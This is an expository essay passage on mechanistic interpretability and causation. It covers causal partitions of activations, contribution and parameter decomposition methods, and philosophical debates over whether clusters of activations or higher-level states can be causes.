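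For a complete layer, the two partitions are the same. A layer is complete if everything about the input that reaches the output passes through it. The behaviour is then T = g(h, ε), where g is the calculation in the later layers and ε is any randomness in choosing the output, which doesn't depend on the input. For a vector v that the network produces on some input,

P(T | h = v) = P(g(v, ε)) = P(T | do(h = v))

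Later layers receive the same vector whether an input produced it or a researcher inserted it. We can therefore group the activations that inputs produce by their effects just by recording the network's outputs. In a transformer, the complete layer is the residual stream at every token position, because later layers can use information from any position.

This result has limited use. If T is the network's final answer, the causal partition groups vectors by the answer they lead to, so it has the same weakness as Azhar's polytopes. To find out how the network reached that answer, we have to study parts of a layer, where the two partitions can differ.

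In the one-sided network from the discussion of learning, two hidden units always have the same value, x, and their outgoing weights are 2 and 0. The output is 2x, so different values of the second unit occur with different outputs, and the observational partition separates them. But changing the second unit alone doesn't affect the output, so the causal partition puts all its values in one group. Like the coin, the input affects both things that vary together. It sets the second unit and, through the first unit, the output.

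The opposite can also happen. If the units' values are x and −x and both outgoing weights are 1, the output is always 0. The observational partition of the first unit's values then has one group, but setting that unit to a new value changes the output. Such exact cancellation is a measure-zero exception to the theorem. But training doesn't pick weights at random and may produce parts that cancel quite reliably, so the theorem gives only weak assurance that trained networks avoid this problem.

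States that the network never reaches cause a different problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recorded activations and outputs generally do not determine the effect of moving the activations in a direction in which they never vary. The one-sided network and its balanced counterpart, with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, have identical recordings, but raising the first unit alone by 1 raises the output by 2 in the one-sided network and by 1 in the balanced one. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 2 would fit the recordings equally well, so the effect could be any number.

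Guo and colleagues studied features in four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder. They predicted how switching off each feature would change the model's score for the right answer. Among cases where there was an effect, a linear probe fitted to recorded activations got the direction of the change right 17–35% of the time. A prediction from the gradient of the output, which requires the model's weights, was right 91–97% of the time. The probe can be right less than half the time because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier tokens.

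In one example, selected after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Decomposing contributions

Slopes also provide a way to group states by how they produce the output, and not just by which output they produce. Shultz and Elman had analysed contributions, each unit's activation times its outgoing weight, in small networks. In a deep network, we can replace the outgoing weight with the slope of the final output y:

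contribution of unit j = hⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ

In the four-vector example, where the output is 10 times the second number, the contributions are (0, 0) for A and C and (0, 2) for B and D. Ordinary clustering of these contributions groups A with C and B with D, which matches their outputs.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, built a method called CODEC on this idea. It has four steps:

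1. Choose a single number to explain, such as the network's score for its preferred answer.
2. Compute each hidden unit's contribution to that number for every input. They mostly used integrated gradients, which averages slopes over several steps from a baseline, so that the contributions add up to the number being explained.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each dictionary entry, called a mode, is a set of units that tend to contribute together.
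4. Trace each mode back to the parts of the input that drive it.

They applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They added up the contributions within each channel, a set of units that look for the same pattern at different places in the image. At every layer they examined, fewer channels made large contributions than had large activations, so many active channels did little for the answer. Contributions also show when a strongly active channel pushes the score down, which activations cannot show because they are never negative in this network.

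The modes matched the 1,000 classes better than modes trained on activations did, especially in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contributions were calculated from the network's score for its own answer and so already contained information about the class.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best matched it and switched off the channels with the largest weights in that mode. For "black widow", switching off 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across all the classes, contribution modes identified such channels more reliably than activation modes, and fewer channels had to be switched off before the network could no longer recognise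 a class.

Some modes represented parts of an object rather than a class. Two modes in layer 7 associated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other things. In a vision transformer, contribution modes again allowed more targeted changes than activation modes, but removing channels worked less well than in ResNet-50.

CODEC also helped explain a three-layer model of the retina, trained to predict how retinal cells respond to natural scenes. The visual pattern that drives a cell changed from moment to moment, depending on which combination of modes was active. This gives neuroscientists specific hypotheses about which cells act together.

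The method's main weakness is that a slope describes only small changes. If two units are active and either is enough to switch on the output, the slope for each may be close to zero, even though the output depends on having at least one of them. Integrated gradients reduces this problem but still has to divide the credit between the two units. The modes in the study also used only positive contributions, so they leave out the opposing effects that the contributions had revealed.

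### Decomposing weights

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into simple mechanisms, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, on the grounds that training stores what a network learns in its weights. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for an input, then ran the network again with only those parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced this step with random removals. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversarial search for the most damaging removals.

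Their method, VPD, rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of pieces. A piece has a reading direction v and a writing direction u. It computes v · h from the incoming vector h and adds that multiple of u to the next layer's totals, so it does nothing when v · h is 0. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the pieces to meet four demands:

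- together, they add up to the original weights;
- as few as possible are important at any one token;
- each is simple, and important on as few inputs as possible;
- the output stays the same when unimportant pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination.

The last requirement is the strictest. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data by using one piece for each training input. Each piece could reproduce the output for its own input when used alone, but the pieces would interfere with each other when several were switched on.

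Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

They compared this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does. The number of features in a transcoder grew almost in proportion to the size of its dictionary, because broad features split into narrower ones. This comparison favours VPD, since the number of groups should depend on the network, not on how many the analyst allows.

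VPD also found mechanisms that span several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. Attention heads select which earlier tokens a transformer draws information from. One head in this model attended mostly to the previous token. VPD traced that behaviour to the interaction of two pieces, which had the same effect in several other heads. When the researchers removed such pieces one at a time, only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and the piece removed was one of these two.

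The pieces are still only approximately right. When the researchers kept just the important ones, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant pieces can also do great damage. The adversary changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps (0 means no change). Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible removal, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

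*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds that removals are not purely causal tests, because the effect of removing one piece depends on the others. The weights alone may also allow many decompositions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. This brings activations back into the analysis as a constraint on what the weights do. They have applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model.

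### Groups depend on the effect and the tolerance

In the simulated brain recording, "contains a vertical bar" is a well-defined cause of the rhythm but not of the pulse, because the probability of a pulse when we draw a vertical bar is 0.8 or 0, depending on whether there is also a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues proved that the causal partition for the full response is the coarsest description that keeps all the information about effects. The modes CODEC finds likewise depend on which output we ask about, and VPD's estimates of importance come from the texts used in training.

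A language model's full response is a probability for every possible next token, and two different vectors will rarely produce exactly the same probabilities. The causal partition could therefore have nearly as many groups as there are vectors. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016), which applied their method to climate data, says there is no prior reason to expect useful coarse variables to be common.

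An analyst therefore has to decide which differences in effect are small enough to ignore. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* sorts continuous effects into bins. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) looks for a compressed description that preserves control over the effect. When the description must preserve all of that control, the method recovers the original causal groups. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) fits the groups to their user's purposes.

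Groups defined by effects may also mean nothing to a person. Some of VPD's pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether v · h was strongly positive or strongly negative. Computation is another obstacle. Training CODEC's autoencoder took only a few minutes per layer, but even a small model has too many combinations of removals to test them all, so VPD has to rely on a sample.

Some evidence suggests that language models' activations form coarse groups that people can understand. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it a great deal. Shea had proposed looking for such boundaries. The regions appear during training and become more distinct with further training or in larger models.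 Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region, so activations that are close together here mostly have similar meanings and effects. A causal partition would also merge distant regions that lead to the same output.

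## Which level of description does the causal work

Suppose a noun cluster passes every test described so far. Any vector inside it switches on the same output, and moving the vector into the verb cluster switches the output off. A sceptic can still deny that the cluster causes anything, because the exact activations and the weights already determine the output. Philosophers of mind have long argued about the same worry, asking whether thoughts can cause behaviour if neurons already determine it.

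### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument. It relies on a principle that List and Menzies state in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*: if a property F is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on F can cause that effect. One property supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, which team is winning a football match supervenes on the number of goals each team has scored.

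Kim argued against the view that mental states are real causes but are not identical to brain states. My decision to eat a peach supervenes on the state of my brain, and that brain state is sufficient to make my hand move, so the decision seems to add nothing to the cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, this is the main argument against such views.

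The argument carries over to a network in three steps:

1. Cluster membership supervenes on the activation vector, since a vector cannot enter or leave a cluster without changing.
2. The activation vector, together with the later weights, is sufficient for the output.
3. By the exclusion principle, cluster membership does not cause the output.

For brains, the second step is a hypothesis about physics. For a network, it is true by construction, so the argument looks even stronger.

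The sceptic argues that clusters cause nothing because they supervene on activations, and the activations and weights are already sufficient for what the network does. The same reasoning would imply that activations and weights cause nothing either. An activation of 0.9 is a pattern of bits in a computer's memory, and each bit is a voltage that could have been slightly higher or lower without changing the bit. The activation therefore supervenes on the voltages without being identical to any exact set of them, and the voltages are sufficient for whatever the computer does next. Anyone who thinks that activations and weights are causes needs another reason to deny that clusters are.

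### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo's answer to Kim is that a sufficient condition can be too specific to be the cause. His example is Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red things. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour was sufficient for the peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson target. Yablo concludes that the peck was caused by the target being red, not by it being scarlet.

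Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, set out the definitions behind this verdict. A property screens off a more specific one if the effect would still have occurred with the general property but without the specific one. Red screens off scarlet in this sense. A cause is proportional to its effect if it meets two conditions:

- it is enough for the effect, meaning that it screens off every more specific version of itself;
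- the effect requires it, meaning that no more general property screens it off.

"Brightly coloured" is too general, because Sophie ignores bright green targets.

We can apply this to the vectors dog (0.9, 0.1), cat (0.8, 0.2), run (0.1, 0.9) and eat (0.2, 0.7), and an output that switches on when a vector's first number exceeds its second. Dog's exact vector is too specific to be the cause, because cat's vector also switches on the output. Being in the noun cluster is enough to switch on the output if every vector in the cluster has a first number larger than its second.

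The second condition is harder to meet. The vector (0.3, 0.1) is 0.6 away from dog and lies outside any tight noun cluster, but it also switches on the output. "The first number exceeds the second" therefore screens off "in the noun cluster", just as red screens off scarlet. Strictly speaking, this larger region is the proportional cause and the cluster is too specific. If the network only ever produces the four recorded vectors, the region and the cluster contain the same two vectors, dog and cat.

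The proportional cause thus depends on which states we count as possible, and Fang and Zhang accept this. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her. If tickling is among the possibilities under study, they see no problem in saying that "red or tickled" is more proportional than "red".

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raised a different difficulty, using a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. We can tell from its value whether Sophie will peck, and the one distinction it draws makes a difference to her, so it seems as proportional as red versus non-red.

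Researchers who patch activations face this problem whenever they rely on a single pair of inputs. Replacing the vector for "dog" with the vector for "run" switches the output off. This result fits the claim that nouns and verbs have different effects, but it fits equally well with the narrower claim that these two vectors have different effects.

Fang and Zhang reply that the general claim is better because it is more informative. If every noun vector has one effect and every verb vector has another, then "dog" and "run" must have different effects. But a difference between "dog" and "run" does not establish the general claim, since "cat" might behave like "run". They prove that if a coarse variable makes a definite difference to an effect, so does every finer version of it. This is a reason to prefer the cluster claim when it is true, but it also means that the claim needs more evidence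 than one swap can provide.

McDonnell (2016) argues that proportionality does not help rescue higher-level causes from Kim's exclusion argument. *Halfway Proportionality* defends one half of the principle and rejects the other as too demanding, but concludes that the defensible half does not block the exclusion argument by itself. A sceptic can also agree that "red" gives the better explanation and still insist that scarlet was the cause. The same response applies to Clark's reply about the struck match, that a good explanation may leave out the details. To go further, we need to say what it takes to be a cause.

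### Changing a cluster means changing a vector

The tests so far use an interventionist definition of cause, like the philosopher James Woodward's. By this definition, a cluster is a cause if moving the network into or out of it changes the output, and nothing else about the move is responsible for the change.

Critics argued that no supervening property can pass this test. To test whether cluster membership causes an output, a researcher would have to change it while holding the output's other causes fixed. The activation vector is one of those causes, and it can't leave a cluster without changing. If the critics are right, interventionism supports Kim's conclusion.

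Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that we should not have to hold the lower level fixed when we intervene on the upper level. An intervention on the upper level has to change the lower level too, in a way that fits the upper-level change, and the lower-level state is not a confounder. This seems right. To find out whether taking the lead excites a football crowd, we would not require the lead to change while the number of goals stays the same, because the lead consists of goals. A confounder would be something separate, such as a firework that went off at the same moment.

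Interventionism therefore allows clusters to be causes but does not guarantee that they are. Woodward holds that the right level is always an empirical question and that moving to a lower level does not always improve an explanation. In the four-word example, an analyst can determine the right level by making swaps between clusters and within them.

### When the coarse cause excludes the fine one

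List and Menzies argue that exclusion sometimes works in the opposite direction from the one Kim had in mind. They define a cause as a difference-maker. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if:

- G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present;
- G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

The first condition rules out causes that are too general, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose from 150 mg upwards, and one patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference to the patient's recovery. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition because 100 mg does not work, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second because 200 mg also works.

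A noun cluster is a difference-maker only if every relevant vector inside it switches the output on and every relevant vector outside it leaves the output off. The totals for dog, cat, run and eat are 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.5, so whether the cluster meets this condition depends on the output's threshold.

| Threshold | Words that switch on the output | Difference-maker when the input is "dog" |
|---|---|---|
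| 0 | dog, cat | membership of the noun cluster |
| 0.7 | dog | dog's own vector |

With the threshold at 0, dog's exact vector fails the second condition. If the layer had not had that vector, the most similar alternative would have been cat's, and the output would still have switched on. The noun cluster therefore excludes the exact vector as a cause, which List and Menzies call downwards exclusion. They show that this happens when a higher-level relation is "realization-insensitive", meaning the effect would still occur after at least some small changes in how the higher-level state is realized. With the threshold at 0.7, the noun cluster fails the first condition because cat leaves the output off. The exact vector then excludes the cluster, which is the direction of exclusion Kim supposed.

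A third possible outcome is that both levels are causes. Suppose we keep the threshold at 0.7 but decide that cat's vector is too different from dog's to count when we ask what happens inside the noun cluster. The cluster now meets both conditions. Dog's vector meets them too, because cat's vector is still the nearest alternative and leaves the output off. The exclusion principle is then false for this system. List and Menzies conclude that the principle holds for some systems and fails for others, so we can't settle whether it holds by thinking about the concept of causation.

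The weak point is the phrase "relevantly similar", because changing what counts as similar changed the conclusion even though the network stayed the same. In a network, we can at least state what we are comparing, for example all the vectors that a given set of inputs produces.

To apply the account to brains, List and Menzies describe experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time. Many different firing patterns produce the same average rate, so List and Menzies say that the monkey's intention, rather than the exact pattern, caused its movement. This also assumes that another pattern with the same average would have produced the same movement. The program's accuracy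 doesn't establish that, because it shows only that the average carries information about the plan. Testing the assumption would require replacing one pattern with another that has the same average, as researchers can do in a neural network.

List and Menzies's verdict also seems to contradict Fang and Zhang's view that every finer version of a coarse cause is still a cause. But List and Menzies compare dog's vector with its absence, which could mean cat's vector or run's, while Fang and Zhang can compare it with run's alone. Having dog's vector rather than run's made a difference to the output, but having it rather than any other vector did not. Stating which comparison is meant removes most of the conflict, and a report of a patching experiment should state it too.

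Kim would object that this is not the kind of causation he meant. He meant production, in which the cause brings about the effect, and he thought this was a stronger relation than one event depending on another. A network's multiplications and additions use activations, and none of them uses the label "noun". List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant, even though he would not have become pregnant without it.

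The notion of production is not much clearer for networks. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0 takes part in the arithmetic but cannot affect the output. If it counts as a producer, production does not tell us what explains the output, and if it doesn't, we are again asking what makes a difference to the output. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the right response to Kim, but thinks Woodward, List and Menzies are wrong to focus on the different ways a mental state can be realised.

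### Ambiguous interventions

Instructions such as "put the network in its verb state" can be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines analyse this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using a made-up medical example. In it, total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
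|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium could mean a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the doctor does it. Without more information, we can only give the range or say that we can't tell. A randomised trial in which every patient took the same drug would not reveal the problem. It would produce one figure, even though a different drug could bring patients to the same total and have the opposite effect.

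A patching experiment that always uses the same vector for a cluster cannot show whether the cluster's members affect the output differently. For example, the readout with both weights at +1 switches on for "run" but not for "eat". A researcher who always used the vector for "run" to represent the verb cluster would conclude that the verb state switches the output on. One who always used the cluster's centre would conclude that it leaves the output off, because the centre's total of 0.95 equals the threshold but does not exceed it.

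Spirtes and Scheines then change the probabilities so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 risk of heart disease. The intervention is still ambiguous, but its effect on heart disease is now determinate. Its effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, remains indeterminate, so whether a coarse state is a well-defined cause again depends on which effect is being considered.

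Fang and Zhang show that having a determinate effect amounts to Yablo's condition of being enough for the effect. The proportional cause is then the coarsest grouping in which every group has a determinate effect. This is the causal partition of Chalupka and colleagues, which philosophers and computer scientists reached in different ways. Fang and Zhang's definition also covers comparisons between variables that don't divide the same set of states, such as red versus non-red and scarlet versus cyan.

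In the cholesterol example, the effect is determinate only if two probabilities are exactly equal. Spirtes and Scheines note that the usual assumptions of causal inference treat such an equality as a coincidence that we can ignore. But networks can produce exact equalities for a reason, such as repeated weights or a threshold that maps many totals to one output.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which two hidden units compare two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The units output (0, 0) if the inputs match, (1, 0) if only the first input is 1, and (0, 1) if only the second is. Both units have the same outgoing weights, so later layers respond only to their sum. That sum is 1 whenever the inputs differ, so the effect on later layers is the same whichever input is 1.

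The state "inputs differ" is a well-defined cause, but its two vectors do not form a cluster. They are 1.41 apart, and each is 1 away from the vector for matching inputs, so agglomerative clustering would first join one of them to the "match" vector.

### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence makes a bolder claim, that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the fine description beneath it. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) proposed the theory in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. It relies on a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states equally often, see which state comes next, and ask how much the first state tells us about the second. In symbols,

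EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state we set),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Take a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it stays where it is. If we set the system to each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 3 bits. Setting it to one of the first seven leaves an uncertainty of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and setting it to the eighth leaves none. The average is (7/8) · 2.81, or 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46, or 0.54 bits.

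Merging the first seven states into one gives a coarse system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If we set the two states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing which state we set removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, nearly double the fine-grained figure. On Hoel's view, the coarse description does more causal work because it leaves out noise.

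This comparison is open to objection because the two calculations use different experiments. We set the eighth state one time in eight at the fine level, but half the time at the coarse level. The next table gives the results when both levels use the same experiment and we choose each state within the group of seven equally often.

| How often we set the eighth state | Fine description | Coarse description |
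|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Merging the states makes no difference in either row. The whole gain came from setting the eighth state more often. This follows from a general rule in information theory that merging a variable's states cannot increase the information it carries about another variable.

Hoel's later paper, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), explicitly connects the choice of interventions to channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry when the sender uses the best mix of signals. On this reading, coarse-graining is a way to find a better mix of interventions. That is reasonable to study, but in this example the capacity is 1 bit at both levels. The coarse description reaches that capacity with a simpler experiment and loses nothing by ignoring the seven separate states, but it has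 no causal information that the fine description lacks.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object in *Causal Emergence* that Hoel's method also allows ambiguous interventions, because it averages over the fine-grained states in a group. If we treated the two ways of reaching medium cholesterol as equally likely, the average risk would be 0.45, which is not the actual risk for either one.

The uniform distribution is even harder to justify for a hidden layer. Activations are continuous, so whether a distribution is uniform depends on the scale used to measure them. If we choose an activation uniformly between 0 and 1, its square falls below 0.25 half the time, but a uniformly distributed square would do so only a quarter of the time. A uniform choice over activation space would also include many vectors that no input produces. An analyst could use the vectors that occur in practice, but then the score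 would depend on the data as well as the network.

### Cells and state spaces

Neuroscientists have a version of this dispute about where to look for explanations. David Barack and John Krakauer describe the two sides in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). On what they call the Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, we explain a cognitive ability by finding which cells are involved, what each one computes and how they connect. We can explain a reflex this way, by following the signal from a sensory cell through the spinal cord to a muscle.

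The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains cognition in terms of the activity of a whole population of cells. We treat that activity as a point in a state space and describe the regions it settles in and the paths it follows. Individual cells and connections implement these movements, but the explanation is not mainly about them. Barack and Krakauer think this view is more promising for explaining cognition.

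The same division exists in research on artificial networks. Tracing particular weights from one unit to the next gives a Sherringtonian explanation, while explaining a model's answer by where its activations lie on a circle of weekdays gives a Hopfieldian one. The weekday experiments support the Hopfieldian approach for that task, since moving the activations around the circle changed the answer as predicted. But a plot of population activity can leave out something that matters, as when the two directions of greatest variation contained the easy feature and missed the hard one.

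State spaces also need a measure of distance. Grujičić points out in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that researchers compare brains with image-recognition networks using several measures of similarity, including correlation and Euclidean distance. She argues that these measures pick out different mechanisms and that the method provides no way to determine which one matters for recognising objects.

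For example, the activity patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1, but they are 3.74 apart in Euclidean distance. They are the same state at different strengths if we compare them by correlation, but may be different states if we compare them by distance. In an artificial network, we can double the activations and see whether the output changes. This is much harder in a brain, so her objection is stronger there.

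### A microprocessor as a test case

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscience's usual methods would work on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. Engineers know its organisation in full. Its registers hold numbers, another unit does arithmetic, and a decoder turns instructions into actions. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

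They first removed the transistors one at a time, imitating brain lesion studies. Nearly half of the removals had no effect, nearly half stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two. Each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, and none is dedicated to a game. If removing a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, that is because the other two games happen not to depend on its job, so it would be a mistake to call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

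They also applied standard statistics to the recordings. Some transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. When they reduced the recordings to a few patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. None of the analyses identified the registers, the arithmetic unit and the decoder as the parts of a working processor.

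The comparison with brains has limits, some of which Jonas and Kording discuss. A chip is precise and has few kinds of parts, whereas a brain is noisy, has many kinds of cells and can often work around small injuries. Removing a single transistor is also unlike damaging a brain region. Another objection is that a whole video game uses almost every part of the processor, so researchers learn little about what a part does from seeing the game fail without it. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for its mechanism. For the processor, simple tasks such as adding two numbers would be a better start.

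These replies weaken the study as evidence about neuroscience, but it still shows that standard statistics can miss an organisation that exists. The chip is described very well at a coarse level, where registers hold numbers and many different voltages count as the same bit. A researcher who thought to copy a register's contents from one run into another would see the program continue with the new number, as this description predicts.

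Geiger and colleagues cite the study among works arguing that even with complete access to a brain, we would still be far from understanding it. They add that researchers often have such access to artificial networks. The hard part is then choosing which groups of states to test.

### An approximate account

Some connectionists doubted that neural networks have a coarse description as exact as a processor's. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguished a conceptual level, which describes a system using symbols and rules, from a subconceptual level, which describes the activations of units. The conceptual description of an ordinary computer program predicts its behaviour exactly, so we can ignore how the machine implements it, but Smolensky argued that only the description in terms of units is exact for a connectionist network.

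Smolensky thought the accuracy of the conceptual approximation depends on the task. He expected it to be good when a person consciously follows a rule, such as a step in long division, and only rough for intuitive abilities such as understanding speech. He compared the conceptual level to classical mechanics and the level below it to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is always slightly inaccurate but works very well for planets, and quantum mechanics explains why.

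This view conflicts with a strict demand for determinate effects. Without its threshold, the four-word network outputs 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for cat, so the noun cluster fails the conditions of Yablo and of List and Menzies. Yet if we predict 0.7 for every noun and −0.65 for every verb, the largest error is 0.15, and these predictions account for 97% of the variation in the output. It would be odd to say that the difference between nouns and verbs plays no causal role here. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* compares this kind of choice to lossy compression, which discards information about causes that we judge insignificant.

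An eliminativist might answer by comparing clusters to caloric, a fluid whose flow people once used to explain heat. The caloric theory also made many good predictions, but when the kinetic theory made better ones, scientists concluded that caloric had never existed rather than keeping it as an approximation. If the account in terms of units is always more accurate, perhaps we should reject clusters too.

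Smolensky thought an important job for the finer theory was to work out where the symbolic approximation is valid and explain why. This standard helps to separate caloric theory from the four-word network. The kinetic theory explains why caloric theory made good predictions, but according to it, nothing in a hot object corresponds to the fluid. In the four-word network, the activations do fall into two groups. The approximation works because the readout weights turn the large gap between the groups into a large difference in output and the small differences within each group into small ones. It would fail for a new vector at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the groups, because the weights would give an output of 0, which neither label predicts.
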